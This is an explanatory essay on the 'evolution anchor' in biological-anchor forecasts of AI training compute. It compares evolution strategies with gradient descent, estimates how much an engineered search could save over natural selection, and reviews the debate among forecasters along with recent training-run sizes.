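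Several theorems make this precise. *Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues, 2019) analysed a simpler search that never estimates a gradient. For a class of smooth, bowl-shaped problems, the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the number of directions that affect the score, but only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Going from a million parameters to a billion would then multiply the trials by 1.5. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces the number of parameters with an "effective dimension", the sum of how sharply the score curves in each direction, which is small if most directions are nearly flat.

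Language models that have already had their main training seem to be in this favourable situation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced MeZO, which makes each update from a single mirrored pair. They used it to fine-tune models of up to 66 billion parameters, which means training them further on a particular task. On a model with 13 billion parameters, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 language tasks. It took 20,000 steps, which is 32 times the 625 that gradient descent took but far below the factor of billions possible under the general theorems.

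Malladi and colleagues attribute this to earlier training, which in their theory leaves a model with few directions that matter for a new task. MeZO worked only when they phrased the task as a prompt that resembled the text the model had already learned to continue.

Storing the result of fine-tuning the 66-billion-parameter model requires only the original model, the random seed, and 20,000 two-byte numbers, one per step. These numbers total 320,000 bits and contain everything the model learned from the new data.

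MeZO can also use less hardware than gradient descent, even though it takes more steps. Backpropagation has to store the signals from the forward run, which in these tests took up to 12 times the memory needed to run the model. For a 30-billion-parameter model, MeZO needed half as many GPU-hours (the number of GPUs times the hours they ran) as gradient descent.

### Games and walking robots

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards because nobody can tell it the right action. Backpropagation can still calculate how to make an action more likely, but the model can learn whether the action was good only from the reward. Standard methods try actions at random and reinforce those that precede high rewards. The noise in their estimates grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, since any of them could have earned the reward. Evolution strategies change the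 parameters once per episode, so their noise doesn't grow in this way. Because both methods estimate a gradient from rewards, we should expect a much smaller gap between them than on MNIST.

Salimans and colleagues found such a gap in 2017. They used evolution strategies to train networks to play 51 Atari games from screen pixels, and compared the scores with published results for A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Training used a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as A3C, but took about the same computation because evolution strategies don't use backpropagation. On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed from 0.3 times (for a swimmer) to nearly eight times (for a two-legged walker) as much data to match another standard method.

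The clearest advantage of evolution strategies was speed. Machines running them in parallel only have to exchange scores, because each can regenerate the others' random numbers from shared seeds. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. The additional cores saved time but hardly changed the total computation, so this advantage doesn't affect an estimate in FLOP.

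*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm, which is closer to natural selection because it never averages its candidates. Each generation had about 1,000 networks with over four million parameters each. The best became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with random changes to its parameters. The best network survived unchanged. On 13 Atari games, A3C had the best score on four, while the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN (another reinforcement learning method) had the best score on three each.

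Some of the games were easy to search, which makes the success of blind mutation less remarkable than it looks. Such and colleagues also generated networks entirely at random and kept the best one, which beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. On humanoid walking, where random networks presumably have little chance, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and still did slightly worse.

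### Fine-tuning language models

Interest in evolution strategies revived in 2025, when researchers used them to train language models on reasoning tasks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each model received a reward only for its whole answer. Each update used 30 randomly changed copies of the model, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

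With the same number of practice questions, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 copies may be enough because few directions matter in a trained language model. Malladi and colleagues explain MeZO the same way.

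Later work has not fully confirmed this lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two models and several tasks. Evolution strategies came within three or four percentage points of GRPO, but GRPO was ahead in every case except one. Abdi and colleagues think the conflict might be explained by differences in how each team set up GRPO, chose its settings or measured success. The two teams also seem to disagree about side effects. Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained to give short answers stayed closer to its original behaviour under evolution strategies than under GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues warn in their title that evolution strategies cause models to lose what they had learned.

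Sarkar and colleagues made large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. A random change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters normally takes nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL builds the change from two lists of 4,096 random numbers, multiplying every entry in one by every entry in the other. The copies of the model can then share most of their arithmetic, which makes training more than a hundred times faster for large models and populations. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same GPU and time.

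That result is about speed, not data efficiency. EGGROLL needs so little memory that it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. Across all updates, it generated about eleven times as many answers as GRPO. The model was also a type that suits large populations unusually well. On the more common transformer models, the two methods performed about equally.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that under a simple model of the score, EGGROLL's shortcut adds about 0.1% to the sampling noise for tables of this size. They also found a way to use one run per random direction instead of a mirrored pair. With equal training time, their version did significantly better in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. Such refinements save a constant factor but don't change the dependence on the number of directions.

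### Training a language model from scratch

All those models had already learned language through gradient descent. To test whether evolution strategies could do this too, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model starting from random parameters. It had about 5 million parameters, used only integer arithmetic and learned to predict the next character of text. The researchers varied the population size from two copies of the model to just over a million.

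With a million copies, the evolved model needed 3.40 bits to encode each character, where fewer is better. A transformer with the same number of layers, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per update, needed 3.58 bits, but training the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With only two copies, as in MeZO, the evolved model did far worse, which suggests that an untrained network lacks the few important directions that make fine-tuning easy.

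The factor of 180 is a poor measure of the gap in computation. Each update of the evolved model required running about a million sequences of text through it. Each gradient descent update ran 16 sequences forward and backward, equivalent to 48 forward runs. If the sequences were equally long, the evolved model therefore needed about 20,000 times as many runs per update. The GPU-hours differ by less because such a small batch leaves most of a GPU idle. The two methods also trained different kinds of network, and the transformer used a basic form of gradient descent. Better-tuned gradient descent would probably have widened the gap.

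### What the gap implies for natural selection

The experiments differ mainly in whether the network started from scratch and whether the competing method had right answers to learn from.

| Task | Starting network | Competitor learns from | Data used by evolution strategies | Computation or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Zhang and colleagues) | Random | Right answers | Equal | 90,000 times the computation for near-equal accuracy |
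| Text (Sarkar and colleagues) | Random | Right answers | Equal | 180 times the GPU-hours |
| Atari (Salimans and colleagues) | Random | Rewards | About 3 times as much | Equal computation, much less time |
| Language tasks (Malladi and colleagues) | Pretrained | Right answers | 32 times as many steps | Half the GPU-hours on a larger model |
| Countdown (Qiu and colleagues) | Pretrained | Rewards | Usually under a fifth | Not compared |

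Natural selection started from scratch and had no correct answers to learn from. An engineer who reran evolution with survival as the only score would have none either, and backpropagation would help little. Gradient descent's large advantages over evolution strategies appear when the data contain the answer, as text does for a model that predicts the next word. These advantages support a large gain in search efficiency over natural selection only if training of that kind can produce human-level intelligence.

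Natural selection also differs from the algorithm in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that evolution strategies combine thousands of individuals into one new candidate at every update, which nature doesn't do. Sexual reproduction achieves something similar more slowly. Leaving aside new mutations, a gene variant's frequency changes over one generation by the average, across all animals, of each animal's relative number of offspring times the difference between its own genes and the population's average. This has the same form as step 4. Because sex keeps moving variants into new combinations, the average comes to reflect each variant's own effect. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues tested didn't mix parents, so its slow progress on humanoid walking is weak evidence about animals that mate.

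Large populations don't change the comparison much, because progress per FLOP stays about the same as long as there are far fewer trials than directions that matter.

Learning within a lifetime makes a bigger difference. Natural selection changes genes, and the animal's experience adjusts individual synapses. So d should be at most the 4.5 × 10^8 letters of the human genome under detectable selection, about a million times fewer than the brain's synapses. It may be much lower if, as Baum argued, genes such as the one that triggers eye development let a single mutation make coordinated changes to many parts.

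The theorems for convex problems imply that full gradients would have an advantage of nearly nine orders of magnitude if every one of those letters mattered separately, or three orders of magnitude if only a thousand directions mattered at a time. Gaining either advantage would require calculating how a change in each gene alters the number of offspring an animal has, and backpropagation can't do that through a real animal's life.

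## Reasons engineered search could need far less computation than evolution

Even without using gradients, an engineer can save computation by changing what the search rewards, how long each test lasts and which variants it tries. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is inefficient as a method for producing intelligence. They expect engineers to avoid these fairly easily, but they don't quantify any of them. Rough estimates are possible for some, and they suggest that the most obvious inefficiencies are not the ones that waste the most computation.

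### What an engineer could leave out

How many offspring an animal leaves depends on its strength, camouflage and fertility as well as its intelligence. A better brain can even be a disadvantage, because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An engineer would score candidates on intelligence directly. Breeders who select animals for one trait also change any trait correlated with it, in proportion to the correlation. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.1 with number of offspring, selecting for intelligence would raise it ten times as fast as selecting for number of offspring, and if the correlation were 0.01, a hundred times as fast. Nobody knows the average correlation over 600 million years. The correlation may have been close to zero for long periods, in which case there is no upper limit on how many times faster direct selection would be.

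Parasites and immune systems evolve in response to each other without either becoming more intelligent, so an engineer would leave parasites out. If disease caused half of the variation in how many offspring animals leave, removing it would double the share due to everything else, so the saving is perhaps a factor of two. This overlaps with the previous saving, since a direct test of intelligence already ignores resistance to disease. Arms races with predators and rivals may be worth keeping, because they can select for intelligence.

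The same lethal mutations keep recurring, no matter how many carriers they kill. A program could record them and avoid retrying them, but this would barely reduce the total neural computation, because many embryos with lethal mutations die before they have much of a nervous system. Even if half of all animals carried such a mutation and lived a full life before dying of it, skipping them would only halve the computation. Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. An engineer who saw one change fail could avoid a thousand similar ones, which might save far more computation, depending on how well the engineer can predict which changes are alike.

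Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although much better designs exist. An engineer could respond by temporarily trying bolder variants or by setting gradually harder intelligence tests. In the Avida experiments, populations rewarded for simpler operations evolved the hardest one, EQU, about once per 26 million programs tested. A billion programs tested without those rewards never produced it, so the intermediate rewards saved at least roughly a factor of ten. Avoiding local optima may have saved less time on Earth. If brains did stagnate for 190 million years of the Mesozoic, skipping that period would shorten the history of nervous systems by only a third.

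In a very deadly environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning, so selection for learning is weak. An engineer could let the animals live longer, but this wouldn't obviously save computation. If doubling the lifespan doubles the advantage of a gene for better learning, the gene spreads in half as many generations, but each animal's brain runs for twice as long, so the total computation stays the same. Longer lives save computation only if the advantage grows faster than the lifespan.

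Shortening the tests looks more promising. Running a simulated human brain for one day instead of thirty years cuts computation by four orders of magnitude, and replacing a nematode's ten-day life with a fifteen-minute test cuts it by three. However, a short test can't measure an ability that takes years to develop, and the ability to keep learning for years may matter most.

The largest saving we can quantify, which isn't on Shulman and Bostrom's list, would come from simulating only the populations in the human line. This might save six orders of magnitude if an engineer could tell from early signs of promise which lineage to keep. Cotra thinks natural populations were probably also far too large for an efficient search, since their size depended on how much food a habitat supplied. Smaller populations may help less than this suggests, because the maximum information that selection can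 gain per animal doesn't depend on population size.

### What designers can do that selection can't

All these savings keep the basic method of varying, testing and selecting. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* lists several other ways designers can work. They can build a part because they plan to add another later, change several interdependent parts at once, learn from a single test, and concentrate on whatever is causing a problem.

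An engineer can save a great deal of computation by changing several parts of a design at once. Suppose an improvement needs two specific mutations that are each useless alone, and each occurs in one birth in 100 million. Both will occur together in only one birth in 10^16, and if a third mutation is required, in one birth in 10^24. An engineer who understands the mechanism can make all three changes in one attempt. But natural selection produced human intelligence, so it presumably followed a path that rarely needed such coincidences. An engineer following the same path would seldom need to make simultaneous changes, so the saving comes mainly from shortcuts that evolution could not take.

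The designers' own thinking also takes computation. The brains of a hundred thousand researchers working for thirty years would perform about 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Training compute figures don't include this, but adding it would still leave the total twelve orders of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP.

### How large the total saving could be

Leaving out other lineages would cut the computation by six orders of magnitude, shorter tests by three or four, and a better score by one or two. Together, these changes would reduce 10^41 FLOP to around 10^30. Each figure depends on a guess about what would still work, and a search changed this much would have little in common with the evolutionary search that succeeded.

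The savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP, the last of which is what one human brain performs in ten seconds.

The estimate of neural computation itself suggests a limit on the possible savings. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP equals thirty years of activity in about 10^17 human brains. Saving more than 17 orders of magnitude would therefore mean finding and training a mind with less computation than one human brain performs in thirty years. Shulman and Bostrom's larger count of neurons is equivalent to about 4 × 10^21 human lives. Even on that count, saving 25 orders of magnitude would require a mind that learns with thousands of times less computation than a human does, and a search for its design that uses almost no computation.

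### Yudkowsky's objection to using the total at all

Yudkowsky doubts that the brain sets any such limit. He points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about a hundred steps in a row while recognising something, whereas a computer chip can take a billion steps in a row each second. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but they often can't imitate it, so he is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain.

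His main objection is that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other does. He recalls an estimate from around 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations, and compares it with the brain's 20 watts of power. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the comparison with watts looks absurd only because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and that comparing operations would look just as absurd if we understood how brains and future AI use computation.

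He also argues that anyone could have seen in 2006 that 10^43 was too high. Rerunning evolution appealed to people because it didn't require knowing how to design a mind. As researchers learned more, the computation needed by the most efficient known method could only fall. People could have expected this without foreseeing gradient descent in particular.

For readers who insist on biological estimates, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a scale with the computation used by evolution at one end and that of a single brain at the other. He says gradient descent moved the computation required ten orders of magnitude towards the brain. He doesn't derive this figure, and it is about twice as many orders of magnitude as the gap Zhang and colleagues found when they trained the same network by both methods. Yudkowsky calls the scale a clever argument for people making a mistake he can't fully correct.

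The forecasters in Yudkowsky's dialogue object that an estimate can't be both meaningless and predictably too high. He grants that the objection is partly fair and restates his position as two separate claims: biological estimates provide very little information about when AI will arrive, and his own view of AI leads him to expect it sooner than Cotra did.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who had used Cotra's report to form his own forecasts, replied that it was reasonable to reject 10^43 as a best guess, but that the figure was still useful as an upper bound. He thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, evolution's total is evidence about the most computation they should need, even if the two processes don't resemble each other.

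He also took the comparison with watts seriously. He wrote that he would want to study power use if AI reliably improved as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions, and he saw more reason to expect people to match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

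Karnofsky answers the claim that the number is irrelevant, but his argument supports a weaker conclusion than Cotra's. He only needs the search gain to be at least one, and his upper bound must still allow for the environment and luck. One reader who sided with Yudkowsky accepted that a complete rerun of evolution would be an upper bound in principle, but thought it was too large and too hard to specify to help with forecasting.

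Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) takes a position between the two. He kept most of Cotra's framework but lowered the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and that AI systems can skip large parts of evolution because they can take in human knowledge. He left the anchor at 10^41 but judged it less likely to be relevant. Someone who accepts his reasons could instead keep the 10% weight and raise the search gain, which would lower the anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt list the effect of his criticism as "downwards" but don't give its size.

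### Machines compared with organs

We can also compare engineers with evolution on problems both have worked on. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report did this for a set of examples and therefore assumed that a human-level AI would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain. The table gives some of the estimates behind that comparison, which date from about 2018.

| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Machine's performance |
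|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay its own cost | 10,000 times worse |
| V100, a GPU from 2017 | Brain | FLOP per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

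A dialysis machine, for example, draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of 170 watts, while a kidney probably uses about half a watt. A typical machine needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as the organ that does the same work, and manufacturing it takes another 100 to 10,000 times as much. The manufacturing estimates convert prices into energy, so they count wages and profits as energy use.

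Whether a human design outperforms an evolved one depends on the measure. A solar panel captures more of the sunlight than a leaf does, but some water plants can double their mass in half a day, while a solar power plant takes about 4,000 days to produce electricity worth its price. An airliner is far larger and faster than any bird, but the smallest flying insect is about 1/300 the length of the smallest drone in the comparison. The sample is also biased because nobody builds an artificial organ that would be hopelessly inefficient, so the worst cases are missing.

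These comparisons measure the quality of the finished designs, whereas the search gain concerns the work needed to find them. People developed modern solar panels in decades, while photosynthesis has had billions of years, so engineers appear to search much faster even where their products are worse. Design quality still affects the anchor to a limited extent, because if engineers end up with a mind that needs ten times as much computation as a brain, each test during the search also takes ten times as much. That cancels one order of magnitude of their savings elsewhere.

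One critic doubted that the gap between natural and artificial designs would be similar across fields, and wanted the comparison repeated for earlier dates. The same estimates include some historical data that supports this doubt. Processors in 2000 did about a thousandth as much computation per joule as the V100, while camera sensors barely improved between 2003 and 2008. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* outlines a more systematic study, but describes it as in progress and without results.

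### Starting from human text

A language model doesn't have to rediscover arithmetic, grammar or the germ theory of disease, because people have written them down. This makes the search smaller rather than more efficient. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 10^13 words. If each word took its writer a second and a half, the writers' brains performed roughly 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP while writing, about 400 times the computation Meta used to train the largest of the models.

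The estimate covers only the time spent writing. Most of what the writers knew came from other people, and the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived would together have performed roughly 10^35 FLOP. Evolution also had to produce their brains, and a model's training compute includes none of this earlier computation. Leaving it out is correct when estimating how much computation AI developers need, since the text already exists, but this doesn't show that finding intelligence from scratch would take equally little.

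Text also mainly records the results of thinking. It explains how to prove a theorem but doesn't describe how a brain changes while learning to prove one. Developers still have to supply a network and a training method that can turn the text into abilities. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that developers use computation very differently from evolution. They put most of it into one large model, after using small models to tune the training process, instead of dividing it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. If a nematode's life takes 10^10 FLOP, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is 10^31 separate lives, and each nematode started with none of what the others had learned.

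### Letting a language model propose the changes

Engineers can also keep the evolutionary loop and replace its random mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. It keeps a collection of programs, each with a score.
2. It shows some of the better programs to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
3. An automatic test runs the changed program and scores it.
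4. Promising programs join the collection and can be the starting point for later changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying a well-known method from 1969 twice takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

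The number of proposals needed has fallen quickly. FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, typically used millions, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's best packing of 26 circles in a square after trying about 150 programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 rounds and also reduced testing by trying each new agent on ten problems first and giving only the better agents a longer test. Random mutation in Avida, by comparison, needed millions of programs to find EQU. These are different tasks, so the counts show only roughly how much the guidance helps.

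Each proposal takes far more computation than a random mutation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to write 5,000 tokens performs about 10^15 FLOP, as much as a human brain in one second. If guidance reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1,000, it saves computation only when each test takes more than about 10^12 FLOP. Testing many of Avida's small programs would take less than that. But if each test runs a human-sized brain for a day, at 10^20 FLOP, the proposals add almost nothing to the total, and guidance would reduce computation by nearly the full factor of 1,000.

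No one has shown that language models can guide a search for new kinds of mind as well as they guide a search for better code. All these systems also need an automatic test that quickly and reliably identifies improvements. Such a test exists for matrix multiplication, but there are only partial ones for general intelligence. Part of the saving in computation again comes from the human-written text the language model was trained on.

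### What evolution may have found that engineers haven't

A fast search still fails if the right design lies outside the range it covers. Lin argues in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* that evolution searched a wider range of brain architectures than engineers do. If so, a large gain measured on a familiar kind of network may not carry over to whatever general intelligence requires.

Evolution may also have found better ways to learn. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, natural selection, from an inner one, the brain it produced. In an answer to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most of what evolution designed was an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including the brain's architecture and what it finds rewarding. He contrasts this with the view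 of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think learning within a lifetime matters less. If Byrnes is right, gradient descent is comparable to the brain's learning, and the human work of inventing it is comparable to evolution.

By the age of 13, a child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words, a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 trained on. This suggests that the brain's learning rule is much better, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, since a child also sees, touches and asks questions, and the model learned far more facts in far more languages. The difference in computation is much smaller. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, about a hundredth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

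Engineers may therefore be able to use a worse learning rule if they have enough data to make up for it. If data are scarce, they might have to search for a better one. If each test had to give a brain-sized model thirty years of experience, a million tests would take 10^30 FLOP, still far below the evolution anchor. Tests on small models would take much less computation, but they could miss a rule whose advantage appears only in a large brain after years of experience.

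## How forecasters used the anchor and what later training runs showed

Forecasters have used Cotra's 10^41 FLOP both as an estimate of the computation AI requires and as an upper bound on it. A criticism can invalidate one use while barely affecting the other. For example, if a search for a better learning rule took 10^30 FLOP, 10^41 would be far too high as an estimate but still correct as an upper bound.

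### One hypothesis among six

Cotra divided most of her credence among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that AI needs more computation than any of them predicts.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
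| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not specified | 10% |

The lifetime median is about 1,000 times the computation one brain performs by age 32, and a tenth of the figure in Epoch AI's guide. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Cotra combined whole probability distributions, but a weighted average of the exponents roughly shows how much each anchor matters. The average for the six anchors is 34.5, almost the same as for the medium-horizon anchor alone. Without the evolution anchor, which is the highest, the average would be 33.7, so including it raises the average by less than one order of magnitude.

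The evolution anchor mostly adds probability to late dates. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every other anchor gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 or earlier, while the evolution anchor doesn't reach 50% until about 2090 and is still at 50% in 2100.

### A ceiling on what AI needs

Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, even with the algorithms of 2020. She considered 75% defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or less.

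One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained it in 2019 with about 10^23 FLOP, less than a second's worth of the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems. If AI needed as much computation as evolution at every stage, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. She also thought few experts who doubted machine learning had considered a training run of 10^41 FLOP, so their doubts weren't good evidence that one would fail.

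Karnofsky used the number mainly as an upper bound. He summarises Cotra's forecast as more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. But he thinks we can set most of the details aside, because computing will probably pass some of her more extreme milestones this century, and that alone strongly suggests that transformative AI is feasible. In his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method but agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

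Leaving out part of the computation matters more if the evolution anchor is used as a ceiling than if it is used as a hypothesis. Simulating a fairly detailed body for every nematode would multiply the total by about 500, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. As a hypothesis, the anchor allows for an error of that size, because Cotra's distribution around 10^41 FLOP has a standard deviation of at least five orders of magnitude. But if rerunning evolution takes 500 times as much computation as the supposed ceiling, an engineer with 10^41 FLOP would run out long before the end. The same problem arises if evolution was lucky. If it needed five equally hard steps and a rerun took 10^46 FLOP, 10^41 FLOP would cover a hundred-thousandth of the rerun. Engineers could make up the difference with better search, but evolution's success doesn't imply that they would.

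Nobody expects to perform 10^41 FLOP on hardware like today's. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs at most 10^15 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, the computation would take 7 × 10^28 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in nearly 18,000 years.

A ceiling can be informative even if no one reaches it. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between 10^27 FLOP and the ceiling, and considers each order of magnitude in that range equally likely. With a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP, there is a 21% chance that 10^30 FLOP will be enough. That chance falls to 15% if the ceiling is 10^47 FLOP, and to 9% if it is 10^61 FLOP.

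This works only for someone with little other evidence. A person who has concluded from trends in machine learning that AI needs about 10^30 FLOP already thinks a requirement near 10^41 is very unlikely, so learning that the ceiling was really 10^61 would hardly change their forecast. Also, someone who knows how much computation a crude method uses still knows little about how much less a cleverer one could use.

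### Proposals to change the number or its weight

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms in one table, partly because so many people relied on the forecast. In a survey they cite, people relied on Cotra's report for AI timelines more often than on any other source except their own view of the subject. The next table lists the proposals that can be expressed as numbers, with their effects on the average exponent and the ceiling. It keeps the evolution anchor's weight at 10% except in the first row, where the other five anchors share the weight it loses.

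| Source | Proposal | Change in average exponent | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | Lower the weight to 3% | −0.6 | 10^41 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Convert sunlight to FLOP at human efficiency | −0.1 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Erdil | Use the Earth's energy budget | +0.4 | 10^45 |
| Erdil | Correct for luck | up to +0.7 | up to 10^47 |
| Meandering Moose | Simulate atoms | +2.1 | 10^60 |

Even the proposal to simulate atoms, which multiplies the anchor by 10^19, moves the average by only about two orders of magnitude. Hobbhahn's change has a small effect for the same reason, since moving seven percentage points of weight to other hypotheses can't change the probability of transformative AI by any given year by more than seven points. His proposal also doesn't change the ceiling.

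Because the estimate left out the environment, Sempere recommended moving timelines slightly later and putting a little less trust in Karnofsky's argument that this century will be decisive. He also suggested being a little more confident in projects that make sense mainly if advanced AI is far off, such as a fund that invests now to give later. He wondered whether people search harder for arguments that favour short timelines, and how closely anyone had checked Open Philanthropy's reports.

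Two criticisms in Ahuja and Schmidt's table are about timing and don't change the 10^41 figure. Lin thought AI might need a more efficient approach than deep learning, and that finding one could take well over thirty years. Yudkowsky expected new approaches to bring AI much sooner. Both objections are about whether computation is what limits AI progress, and if it isn't, a better estimate of the evolution anchor can't improve the forecast.

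### Whether the success of deep learning counts against the anchor

Erdil asked in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* how much to adjust the figure for luck. Jacob Cannell, who had written about the energy efficiency of brains, replied that the figure wasn't worth adjusting. In his view, a theory is more credible if it is simple and fits what has already happened. He wrote that the theory that AI needs as much computation as all of evolution "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning". He therefore considered it too improbable to take seriously, and thought it undermined Cotra's whole report. He preferred a simpler model, in which an AI system gains an ability once developers can afford to train a network equivalent to the smallest part of a brain that does the same job.

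Erdil answered that 10^41 is an upper bound on the computation AI might need, and that Cotra didn't use it as her central estimate. An upper bound allows for methods that need less computation, so their success isn't evidence against it.

This is a good defence of the ceiling but not of the 10% weight. A hypothesis about the requirement does make predictions, and Cannell's objection resembles Cotra's own point about AlphaStar. In a further reply to this objection, Erdil noted that training compute had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and he didn't think the resulting progress was strong evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP.

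The strength of the evidence depends on what the evolution hypothesis predicts for small training runs. Cotra's weights give odds of 1 to 8 for the evolution anchor against the five anchors that require less computation. If deep learning's success was ten times as likely under those five, the odds fall to 1 to 80, and the evolution anchor keeps about 1% of the six anchors' combined credence. If it was only twice as likely, the evolution anchor keeps about 6%. The smaller ratio makes sense for someone who thinks that most skills take little computation to train and that only one critical ability, such as learning new things from few examples, takes as much as evolution used. Cotra describes the hypothesis in roughly this way, so early success at games and language doesn't refute it, though each further ability that models acquire leaves fewer that could require that much computation.

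### The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP by June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). The largest known run at the time was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in mid-2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018.

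The size of a training run isn't all that matters, however. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

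The table compares these runs with Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all nervous systems together.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time all nervous systems need for as much | 10^41 divided by the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 millionths of a second | 6 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar (2019), GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 | a hundredth of a second | 10^18 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 10^26 | at most 10 seconds | at least 10^15 |
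| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds | 2 × 10^14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | just under 10^27 | under 2 minutes | just over 10^14 |

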